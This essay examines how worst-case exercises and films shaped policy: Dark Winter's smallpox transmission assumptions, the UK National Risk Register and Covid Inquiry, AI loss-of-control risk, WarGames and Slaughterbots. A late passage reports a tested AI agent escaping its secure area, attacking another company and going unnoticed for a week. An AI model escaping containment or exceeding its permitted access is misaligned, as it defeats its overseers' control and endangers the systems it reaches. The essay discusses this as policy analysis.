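| 10 (Dark Winter) | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |

If a third of patients die, as in the script, the last generation of cases includes a million deaths at the designers' transmission rate, compared with 27,000 if each patient infects three others.

Whether the vaccine shortage becomes a crisis also depends on the transmission rate. The script allowed 100 contacts for each case. At three new infections per case, there would be a total of 120,000 cases by 6 February, with 12 million contacts. The existing stock would just cover them, even if vaccination did nothing to slow the disease. The script also had factories delivering 12 million new doses a month from late January. At ten new infections per case, the stock would run out during the third generation of cases. Real officials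 would waste some doses and miss some contacts, but at the lower rate they would have had a chance of avoiding a crisis.

Lakoff says the designers analysed 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and modelled theirs on Yugoslavia's in 1972 because its rate of spread would produce a cascading crisis, not because that rate was the most likely. Barrett describes the choice more neutrally, as an estimate from the 34 outbreaks and an assumption that only 20% of Americans were immune. The two accounts are compatible, but of the two, only Lakoff claims that the designers chose the rate for effect.

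### Smallpox in real outbreaks

Henderson noted in *Bioterrorism as a public health threat* (1998) that nobody had effectively used smallpox as a modern weapon. With no attacks to copy, researchers had to rely on cases in which a traveller brought the disease into a country that had eliminated it.

Most estimates from these outbreaks are well below ten. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War and found that the first cases infected a median of two people each, with a range from 0 to 38. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say that a patient seldom infected as many as five others. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001), led by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), assumed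 three. But Dark Winter's first briefing told players that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others.

For a large attack, however, the average number of people each patient infects is a better figure than the median, because 3,000 people infected at once would include the few who spread the disease widely. Five outbreaks in which the first patient infected 0, 1, 2, 4 and 38 people have a median of two but an average of nine. This helps the designers' case, but Fox News quoted CDC researchers as concluding that the chance of an average above two "cannot be demonstrated reliably".

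The same reasoning is also a reason not to borrow a transmission rate from one bad outbreak. Barrett recounts that the Yugoslav epidemic began with a man who had returned to Kosovo from Mecca and is thought to have infected 11 people. None of the 37 passengers on his bus or the 21 members of his household caught it from him. One traveller can infect ten people through bad luck, but for 3,000 people in three cities to average ten, and for the 30,000 they infect to do the same, something must make nearly all of them more infectious or the people around them more vulnerable.

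The designers could attribute this to low immunity among Americans, more travel than before, and doctors who had never seen the disease. They pointed out that smallpox had never broken out in such a crowded, mobile and unvaccinated population. Barrett replies that an outbreak in south-eastern Nigeria, one of the best precedents for an unvaccinated population, spread modestly and mostly among close contacts.

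The designers also assumed that each case would infect ten people in every generation, although people react to an epidemic. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks* examined European smallpox over the same years, 1958 to 1973, and estimated that control measures cut transmission by 75% after the imported cases. If Dark Winter's first victims had infected ten people each and each later case had infected 2.5, the last generation would have had 187,500 cases instead of 3 million, which is still a catastrophe. But the European authorities had vaccine and only a handful of first cases to trace, so a 75% cut may be too much to expect after a mass attack.

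Yugoslavia imposed a quarantine, vaccinated nearly all of its 20 million people, and brought its epidemic under control. Ristanovic, Gligic and colleagues count 175 cases and 35 deaths, the largest outbreak in Europe since the Second World War. Meltzer and colleagues found that Yugoslavia vaccinated about five times as many people per case as any other country they considered. Dark Winter assumed that smallpox would spread at the Yugoslav rate, but its vaccine stockpile was too small for a response like Yugoslavia's.

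Barrett mainly objects that the designers used the number but ignored the reasons for it. Kosovo had 5% of Yugoslavia's population and 71% of the cases. Up to 30% of its people were unvaccinated, it had fewer and worse clinics than the rest of the country, and border officials checked pilgrims only for cholera. A briefing that included these facts would have let the players do something about poor districts with few clinics, whoever had released the virus. Barrett partly concedes that it would have been harder to fit into a two-day exercise about national security.

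Better data may eventually narrow the dispute. *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977* describes how researchers transcribed handwritten records of 3,255 cases and made them public.

### The designers' defence

*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) says that the designers built the exercise to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face in a biological attack. They never presented it as a forecast. Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh medical school, which O'Toole's team joined in 2003, says that it was meant to shock influential people with a "realistic and plausible" scenario. The organisers' account says that European smallpox victims could infect 10 to 20 others, so the exercise's transmission rate was cautious by their own reading of the history.

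This is a reasonable defence of using a severe case. Engineers load a structure heavily to find out where it breaks, and planners can choose a severe epidemic to find the gaps in an emergency system. Most of the gaps that Dark Winter exposed existed whatever rate the exercise assumed. American hospitals had few isolation rooms, and federal and state officials had not settled who would control the vaccine.

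The defence is weaker as a reason to make disaster unavoidable, because if every policy fails, the players can't learn which one fails less badly. At three infections per case, vaccinating contacts and vaccinating whole cities might have led to different endings that the players could have compared. J. Michael Lane, a former head of the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, also objected to the assumption that officials would fail to isolate the sick, calling it "totally unrealistic" in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*. Lane argued that patients can't pass on the virus until symptoms appear, by which time most are too ill to leave their beds.

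The scenario is plausible if that means only that such an epidemic could happen, since some real first cases have infected ten or more people. Officials would be wrong to treat the projection as the probable result of an attack.

### Briefings and vaccine purchases

Nunn testified about the exercise to a House committee in July 2001, a month after playing the president. At one congressional hearing, the chairman watched a video of the simulated outbreak and said it had felt like being in the middle of a movie. Hamre had warned the chairman beforehand that it was a simulation.

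The September 11 attacks made the exercise much better known. Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing. Pitt Med reports that after O'Toole and others briefed Cheney that month, the government ordered new vaccine "within the week". This is the most specific claim of Dark Winter's influence, and it comes from people who took part. But the magazine had an interest in its new professors' success, and it cites no order or contract.

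The script mentions a CDC contract for 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine, with the first deliveries due in 2004, so officials had decided to enlarge the stockpile before the exercise. Dark Winter may have made them buy more vaccine sooner. By the time Pitt Med published its account, the United States had 300 million doses, enough for everyone.

The effect of the exercise is nearly impossible to separate from that of September 11, because Cheney asked for the briefing soon after the attacks. The effect of the anthrax letters is a little easier to separate. Someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and politicians that autumn, and *Bioterrorism*, an article for plastic surgeons, reports that 22 people were harmed, five of whom died. The CDC already had a bioterrorism office that gave local health departments $40 million a year, so the article overstates the change when it says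 that the United States set up national programmes for medical preparedness only after the letters. The letters did show that somebody would use a biological weapon, which no exercise could do. But if the order really followed the September briefing within a week, it came before the public knew of any anthrax case.

The case for buying vaccine did not depend on the tenfold rate. Meltzer and colleagues assumed 100 initial infections and three new infections per case, and estimated that officials would need about 9 million doses, or 29 million at the cautious end of their range. Even the Fox News commentary that accused Dark Winter of causing hysteria called it rational to speed up the 40-million-dose order. Stored vaccine costs money but harms nobody until someone uses it, so people who disagreed about the rate could support the same purchase.

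### The plan to vaccinate health workers

Vaccinating people before any attack was a harder decision, because the vaccine can cause serious illness and occasionally death. In December 2002 President Bush announced a voluntary plan that began with health workers and aimed to reach 10.5 million people in phases.

The assumed transmission rate greatly changes how likely an attack must be for vaccinating 10.5 million people to save lives on average. In the Dark Winter script, about 12 million doses killed 200 people, so 10.5 million would kill 175. This example assumes that vaccination would also prevent a tenth of the deaths in an attack. At a transmission rate of ten, an attack would kill a million people, and the chance of an attack has to exceed about 0.2%. At a rate of three, an attack would kill 27,000, and the chance has to exceed about 6.5%. The vaccine death rate and the one-tenth are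 only illustrative, but changing either one changes both thresholds by the same factor, so the second stays 37 times as high as the first.

Lane wanted to vaccinate about 40,000 emergency workers in advance and, after an attack, only the contacts of patients. Supporters of wider vaccination pointed to exceptional outbreaks. In Meschede, Germany, in 1970, a patient with an unusual cough infected 19 people, including a visitor who had only stepped into the hospital lobby. Ken Alibek had headed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and his company was by then researching treatments for biological weapons. He argued that even a small outbreak would be economically and psychologically devastating.

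Scientific American reports that the plan relied partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and that the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had referred to Dark Winter several times. Barrett writes that briefings to Cheney and the national security adviser won support for the vaccination campaign, but cites SourceWatch, a volunteer-edited website. Neither source identifies a planning document that used ten infections per case. Critics are therefore right that a rare transmission rate entered the debate at the top of government, but they have not shown that it became an official planning figure.

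The approaching war with Iraq probably influenced Bush's smallpox vaccination plan more than Dark Winter did. He announced the plan eighteen months after the exercise but only two months after the intelligence agencies declared high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. An invasion would give Iraq a motive to use them. The two influences overlapped, because Dark Winter had also implicated Iraq. In the exercise's last meeting, the players read that an Iraqi defector blamed Iraq for the attack. The script called this claim "highly credible" despite the lack of forensic evidence. Barrett thinks implicating Iraq brought a political agenda into the exercise and risked discrediting its other lessons.

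In the end, about as many civilians received the vaccine as Lane had proposed, a tiny fraction of the 10.5 million. Some developed heart inflammation. The programme began without a scheme to compensate people injured by the vaccine, which discouraged volunteers. The CDC's vaccine advisers recommended ending the programme.

The Institute of Medicine, then part of the National Academies, convened a committee to advise the CDC on the smallpox vaccination programme. The committee found that the government had moved extraordinarily fast, given confusing and contradictory information, and never clarified the programme's goals. It saw no evidence that the vaccinations had made the country better prepared, and stressed that vaccination was only one part of preparing for smallpox. It wanted the CDC to be free to speak with authority about the scientific reasons for the policy. If officials had published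 those reasons, doctors could have seen what rate of spread the officials assumed and how likely they thought an attack was.

### Later exercises by the same designers

O'Toole and Inglesby ran another smallpox exercise, Atlantic Storm, on 14 January 2005, with current and former officials playing the leaders of European and North American countries at a summit. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Atlantic Storm* lists separate documents on the method of attack, the epidemiology of smallpox and how the designers projected the cases, so readers can check these assumptions separately. Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* reports that the scenario ended with nearly 90,000 dead, less than a tenth of Dark Winter's projection. The attacks differed, so the totals don't show how much of the drop came from a lower rate of spread. The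 smaller epidemic still put the players under pressure, because countries with vaccine had to decide whether to share it with countries that had none.

The Johns Hopkins centre later erred in the other direction. In Event 201, an exercise it held in October 2019, each patient passed a fictional new coronavirus to 1.7 others. Nautilus notes that patients with Covid-19, which appeared soon afterwards, each seemed to infect 2 to 2.5. One case leads to about 200 new cases in the tenth generation at a rate of 1.7, and about 9,500 at 2.5. The scenario was still severe, because the fictional virus killed 10% of patients. Eric Toner, who directed the exercise, called its model "relatively crude" and said its only purpose was to prompt discussion.

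## Britain's reasonable worst-case scenarios, from pandemics to AI

The designers of Dark Winter and Event 201 could make their epidemics as severe or as mild as they liked. British officials, by rule, describe each danger to the country as a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of the risk after they set aside highly unlikely variations. Without a common rule, one department might plan for a bad storm and another for the deadliest terrorist attack in history, and ministers could not sensibly compare the two.

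The government keeps the full results, the National Security Risk Assessment, secret. Since 2008 it has published a public version, the National Risk Register, for businesses, voluntary groups and emergency planners. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026.

### How a risk gets into the register

According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, each risk belongs to a department or other public body, which estimates how likely the risk is and how much harm it would do. The health department, for instance, is responsible for pandemics. Panels of experts from universities, industry and charities then challenge the estimates.

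In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government sorts likelihoods into five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. The likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because those threats change faster. Officials score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on the most severe consequences in seven areas that include human welfare, the economy and essential services. The 2026 edition has 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios.

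Unlike the American intelligence scale, these bands include risks below 1%. But two risks in the same band can have different annual probabilities because their time horizons differ. A 4% chance of an attack within two years is about 2% a year, while a 4% chance of an accident within five years is about 0.8% a year.

The rules for including a risk matter more than the scores, because a risk that officials leave out gets no score. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released a 2019 guide that explains these rules. A risk generally needed evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. (The guide also gives this minimum as 0.00001%, which is one in ten million and must be a mistake.) An attack could instead qualify through credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable to it.

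The scenario had to be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent. Officials could leave out a risk if they did not have enough evidence to assess it, or if its impact resembled that of a more likely risk. Leaving out risks with similar impacts keeps the list short, but it assumes that they call for similar preparations.

### A huge influenza and a tiny SARS

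That assumption failed in 2020. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, examined the government's earlier risk assessments in the *Module 1 report* (2024). Officials had only two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease in people, an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | New disease: deaths | New disease: people ill |
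|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The influenza figures come from two assumptions, that half the population falls ill and that 2.5% of those people die. The 2019 total is higher only because the population had grown. For a new disease, the health department's only model was the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus with one confirmed case in Britain. The department relied on SARS even though a committee of government advisers, which in 2013 had called another such outbreak likely, had cautioned that it could say nothing more about likelihood or impact.

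Covid-19, also caused by a coronavirus, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, about a thousand times the death toll in the 2019 scenario for a new disease and about a quarter of the toll in the influenza scenario. The assessments included no scenario with a toll between those two.

The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about whether the response would work. Because officials found the effect of the government's countermeasures hard to predict, the estimate of influenza deaths assumed they had none. The 2019 scenario for a new disease assumed that basic contact tracing would bring it under control. Neither scenario covered a new disease that contact tracing failed to stop.

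Officials left such a disease out because they assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic, not because of the likelihood floor. Hallett rejected several witnesses' claim that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen, because SARS and MERS, another deadly coronavirus, had made a larger outbreak foreseeable. Officials expressed their confidence in the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything". Their assumption was fair for consequences, since any severe pandemic fills hospitals and keeps workers at home, but it also determined which countermeasures the government prepared. The only national pandemic strategy, written for influenza in 2011, stated that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible. It was a plan for coping with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, and it relied on people following advice voluntarily.

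### What Cygnus rehearsed

In October 2016 the government tested its influenza plans in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. More than 950 people took part, from the health service, 13 government departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, local emergency groups and six prisons. They worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The exercise was set in the seventh week of a pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

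Cygnus found real weaknesses. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would need a great deal of support to take them. Staff relied on memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans. The exercise report concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

The exercise started in week seven, though, so it skipped the period in which a government might try to stop the virus spreading. An earlier exercise, Alice, covered that period. In February 2016 its players faced an imaginary MERS outbreak of 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts, and discussed how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people the year before. They proposed 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. But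 the health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and it left some unfinished, including the planning for quarantine.

Cygnus therefore began after containment had failed, while the outbreak in Alice stayed small enough for existing public health teams to handle. Hallett found that no exercise in any of the four nations had tested a new disease on the scale of an epidemic or pandemic, so nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or lockdown. Public Health England, the agency responsible for disease control, never planned to do mass testing or tracing itself. The government had to build both systems from scratch in 2020.

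The scenarios were only part of the problem. In February 2017, after Cygnus, a committee of ministers agreed that planners should describe pandemics with various characteristics. The committee also wanted work on more radical ways to control transmission, and on whether people outside essential services should stay at home. Britain would need much of this work three years later, but the board that officials set up to follow through on Cygnus left all three tasks out of its work plan. The committee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. The board's managers complained that the health department had not committed enough staff and money.

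A third scenario, for a coronavirus pandemic, might also have led to no action. South Korea and Taiwan, which responded faster in 2020, had learned from real outbreaks, and people learn less from a written scenario. George Osborne, the chancellor until 2016, told the Inquiry that nobody had thought a lockdown possible until China imposed one. Planners with a better scenario might still have dismissed a lockdown as unthinkable.

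### The argument over single scenarios

Hallett found five flaws in the risk assessments, listing first their heavy reliance on a single scenario and its likelihood. The third of the report's ten recommendations was to assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk instead of a single worst case. Hallett also wanted planners to give likelihood less weight. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method for the government in 2021, had likewise advised basing decisions on impact and the country's ability to respond, because nobody can estimate likelihood confidently for every risk.

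Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, objected that planning for several pandemics would have taken more staff than the secretariat had. The objection has some force, because Hallett suggested that a pandemic strategy should cover diseases that kill anywhere from 0.01% to 10% of patients. If half the population falls ill, as in the 2019 scenario, that means between about 3,300 and 3.3 million deaths, and each scenario in that range would need its own estimates for hospitals, schools, transport and the economy. Doing this for every risk in the register would be a huge job. But the government had ranked pandemic influenza as its most serious emergency risk since 2005, and planning for two or three versions of that one risk seems manageable.

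The advice to give likelihood less weight is harder to follow. Planners who ignored likelihood entirely could not choose among catastrophes, because anyone can invent a worse one. Hallett didn't go that far, and accepted that no government can foresee everything. The sensible reading of the advice is that officials should not drop a severe scenario just because another is more likely.

People can also misread a worst case. In a 2010 review of the swine flu response, Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, worried that readers would mistake the reasonable worst case for a prediction. The opposite seems to have happened in early 2020. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* reports that Mark Sedwill, then head of the civil service, testified that the government acted slowly because it focused on how likely the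 worst case was and paid too little attention to what would probably happen.

Hallett's later findings on the response, reported in Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, are consistent with this. All four governments knew that up to 80% of people would catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, yet they wasted February 2020. By then, too mild a scenario could not explain the delay. A worst case gives ministers an easy reason to wait, since they can hope it won't happen. Printing an expected case beside it would weaken that reason.

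### Disease X

In January 2025 the government agreed that it should not base its planning on a single scenario, but it was less definite about replacing the method. In a progress update that July, the UK government (2025) promised to review how its assessments could refer more prominently to variations and additional scenarios. It also began work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that starts from what the country can do and tests this against a broader range of scenarios. A national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, was due that autumn, and the government planned further large exercises every year from 2026 to 2030.

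The 2026 register no longer ties its pandemic scenario to influenza. It uses "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic from an unidentified germ. The change is an improvement because a hospital or council that plans for an unknown germ can't assume that influenza drugs will work. The government gives the scenario the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. According to the guide, the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than the scenario's figure.

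That figure, however, is still 50% of the population, as it was for influenza in 2014. As before, the register lists a smaller outbreak of an emerging disease, such as Ebola, separately from the large epidemic. The *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) from the UKHSA, which took over disease control from Public Health England, gives more detail and compares a selection of health threats over the next five years.

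The likelihood estimate is also less certain than it looks. A 2018 briefing for the incoming health secretary put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year because there were three in the twentieth century. That is about 14% over five years, within the register's 5–25% band. But three events in a century are too few to estimate the rate precisely. By the usual statistical test, they are compatible with a true rate of about 0.6% to 9% a year, or 3% to 35% over five years, which extends into three of the register's five bands. Pandemics are among the better documented catastrophes, yet historical frequency can't place them in a band without expert judgement.

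### Where the government files AI

The UK government divides its risks into acute and chronic ones. An acute risk is a distinct event that demands an emergency response, such as a flood or a bombing. A chronic risk gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life over many years. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses chronic risks by a different method. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them. In the register itself, departments must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse. The guide's main example for AI is cyber attacks, which AI can speed up and enable less skilled attackers to carry out.

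Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily stop them, does not fit neatly into this scheme. It might build up over years as people hand more decisions to AI, which sounds chronic, or happen within days when a system escapes from its developer, which sounds acute. Climate tipping points, thresholds past which a change becomes hard to reverse, raise the same difficulty. Answering a parliamentary question about them in October 2025, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the register focuses on acute events "likely to occur over the next two-five years" (Jarvis, 2025, *Climate Change*). "Likely" can't mean probable here, since the register includes a national power outage that the government calls highly unlikely.

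According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next risk register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. In an answer dated 25 February and titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) did not say whether it would, but said that the 2025 register mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included loss of control.

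Another question asked how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control across departments. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, replied for the science department on 5 March that many experts take the possibility seriously (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Narayan described research at the government's AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, but named no body that coordinates departments and no plan for what they would do. Research may prevent a loss of control, but the government still needs to decide who would respond if one happened.

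The July 2026 edition did not change this. Defence Online (2026) counts seven new risks in it. Going by the official guide, these are a cyber attack on the water supply, a cyber attack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, a widespread IT failure, interference in democracy, serious disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* notes some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties. None of the new risks is a loss of control over AI. Since the minister pointed to no such entry in the 2025 edition, the public register appears not to have one. The secret assessment might include one, because the government doesn't publish its most sensitive risks individually. However, Jarvis mentioned only the science department's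 list.

*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on a campaign that more than 125 British lawmakers support. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads it through the campaign group ControlAI. The campaigners want the government to recognise superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to national and global security. This is broader than Mohamed's question, because ministers could make such a declaration without writing any scenarios. In April, four MPs (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026) made the more practical demand that the government give Parliament and the public its analysis for managing the chronic technology risks, including those from AI.

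### Whether officials could assess a loss of control

The government has decent reasons to keep loss of control over AI out of the register. People use the register to decide how many generators to buy and which staff to train, so each scenario needs figures for deaths, costs and days without power. Nobody has seen a disastrous loss of control, so the department responsible for the risk would have to invent most of the figures. Local planners might then trust an invented number as much as one based on a century of floods. And once officials had included one scenario without a track record, they would find it harder to refuse the next.

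The government can also say that it is already preparing. It plans for the consequences that many emergencies share, and a loss of control over AI would probably reach the public as a cyber attack, a power cut or a communications failure, all of which are in the register. Preparations such as a stock of generators are useful even if no AI disaster happens.

But officials reasoned in much the same way when they let influenza stand for every pandemic. Emergencies with the same effects can need different countermeasures. After an ordinary power failure, engineers repair the grid. If an AI system had caused the failure and was still running, somebody would also have to find it, shut down any copies on computers abroad, and get help from a developer that is probably American. Rehearsing a blackout doesn't teach officials to do this. (RAND has run an exercise on loss of control for American officials.)

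The floor on likelihood creates a different problem, because a short record can't show whether a new risk is above or below it. If AI agents capable of causing a disastrous loss of control had existed for five years and none had done so, that record would, by the usual statistical test, be compatible with any yearly risk from zero to 45%. To show from experience alone that the risk was below 1 in 100,000 a year, officials would need about 300,000 uneventful years. Whether the risk is included therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the 2019 rules, it fell on whoever proposed the risk, so a danger could be excluded simply because it was new.

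Lowering the floor wouldn't help, because officials would have no more evidence for a chance of one in a million. The rule for attacks is more promising. Officials don't need to know how often terrorists have used a particular weapon if they have good evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability. They could assess an AI system in a similar way, by asking whether it can evade human control, whether it tends to act against its instructions, and whether the systems around it would stop it. The AI Security Institute already studies the first two questions, according to Narayan. The comparison is imperfect, because a tendency seen in a laboratory test is not the same as a terrorist's intent. Still, officials could examine and dispute the evidence, and revise the entry as models changed.

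Later in July 2026, after the new register came out, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Ahmed cites reports that the agent was outside its test area for a week before OpenAI noticed. This partial precedent weakens the objection that a loss of control is too speculative to describe. A department could now write a credible scenario in which an escaped agent goes unnoticed for longer and reaches a hospital network or a water company.

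The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, since Hugging Face detected and contained the agent. If officials based their worst case on that event alone, they could repeat the mistake they made with SARS, when they modelled every new disease on a small outbreak. They would also need at least one much larger scenario, and they would need to say plainly that its likelihood is a matter of judgement.

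An entry in the register would not by itself make Britain ready. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the government's list for fifteen years, and the plans still failed. But an entry has practical effects that a declaration about superintelligence lacks. The Cabinet Office now jointly leads planning for risks that would affect the whole country, partly in response to Hallett's complaint that no single department can manage them. A marked rise in a risk's impact also makes it a priority for the national exercise programme. A scenario listed only in the science department's own register does not automatically get Cabinet Office involvement or priority for exercises.

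## Fiction that reached officials: WarGames and Slaughterbots

Britain requires supporting evidence before it adds a danger to its risk register, but two films about machines and weapons reached senior officials without passing any official test of plausibility. *WarGames* (1983), a Hollywood thriller, led President Ronald Reagan to ask about computer security, and the United States adopted a policy on it the following year. Campaigners made *Slaughterbots* (2017) to win support for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which governments have still not agreed to negotiate.

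### Reagan's question

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for unreleased video games dials into a NORAD computer without knowing whose it is. He starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The military has given the computer control of its missiles, and the computer shows officers a Soviet attack that isn't happening, then tries to launch the missiles.

Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, as Fred Kaplan recounts at the start of his history of cyber war, *Dark Territory* (Simon & Schuster, 2017). Four days later, he met cabinet members and congressmen at the White House. According to MEL Magazine's oral history, *How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*, he put down his index cards and asked who had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail.

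Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Kaplan (2016) writes that Vessey came back a week later and told him "the problem is much worse than you think". Officials wrote a series of memos and studies, and in September 1984, fifteen months after asking, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on securing the government's telecommunications and computers.

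Much of the plot of WarGames was far-fetched. People controlled American missile launches, so no computer could start a war by itself. Officials took up only the claim that an outsider could break into sensitive computers, which they could check against real machines. That claim could be true even if the teenager's method would not have worked, because an intruder might get in by many other routes.

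One of the claims set aside from WarGames, that a simulation could be confused with a real war, had a precedent. In November 1979, data from a test scenario got into NORAD's live warning system, and its screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers worked out within minutes that the attack was false. In the film a hacker causes the confusion, whereas in 1979 it was a mistake by NORAD's own staff.

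### How much the film caused

Vessey answered within a week, too soon for an original study of the military's computers, which suggests that the Pentagon already knew about the problem. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had been warning since 1967 that outsiders could get into networked computers, and he had also advised the film's writers. So the warning that alarmed Reagan when he saw the film came partly from an expert whose work the Pentagon had paid for.

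Besides the film, a real hacking case influenced officials during those fifteen months. In the summer of 1983 the FBI caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. A House subcommittee held hearings that September and watched a clip of *WarGames*, as another committee would watch Dark Winter's news videos in 2001.

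New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. That seems right about the president's question, which he asked in front of witnesses because he had seen the film. The claim is harder to support for the directive, because officials already knew about the weakness and might eventually have persuaded a president to act. The film probably made this happen sooner and at a higher level.

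The film offered no remedy, and officials could agree that a break-in was plausible but still disagree about who should prevent it. The directive put the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of protecting computers across the government, including those of civilian agencies. Many in Congress disliked giving a spy agency that role, and a 1987 law gave responsibility for civilian agencies' computers to the National Bureau of Standards.

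### A film made for a campaign

In *Slaughterbots*, which is less than eight minutes long, a chief executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at the person's head and sets off a small explosive charge. He says a $25 million order buys enough of them to kill half a city. Unidentified attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians and student activists picked out from social media.

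Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had the idea for *Slaughterbots*, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, funded the film. They released it on 12 November 2017. That month, campaigners showed it in Geneva, where governments were discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

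Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that a senior Defense Department official had assured him autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Russell had never worried about that, and decided to show people what he did mean. The media scholar Weber (2023) thinks he was right to try, and argues in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* that Hollywood's conscious machines distract people from the weapons that existing software makes possible.

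Earlier campaigners had stressed other dangers. Russell (2022) recalls a 2013 letter from Human Rights Watch warning that robots would lack compassion and might shoot children holding toy guns. His own argument was that a soldier can kill only so many people, but once software chooses the targets, a small group can launch as many weapons as it can buy. He compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees.

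### Paul Scharre's objections and the replies

Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in December 2017, he called the film effective propaganda but a failed argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed, but thought the film's other assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), a commentary that opposes a ban, reprints his list of these assumptions: that governments will mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works, that governments can't keep such weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks.

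Russell and three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute replied in the same magazine in January 2018. On manufacture, they argued that a weapon that needs no individual supervision can be used for mass killing by anyone who has enough of them. If so, an army that ordered a million small drones for ordinary fighting would have a weapon of mass destruction, even if its government had not wanted one. Russell had told Crowder that a wartime crash project could produce the film's drones in under two years. A writer for Lawfare, a site on national security law, estimated that a drone's computer, sensors and communications would fit in a package the size of a sugar cube. These estimates suggest that governments could build the drones, but Scharre doubted that they would choose to build so many.

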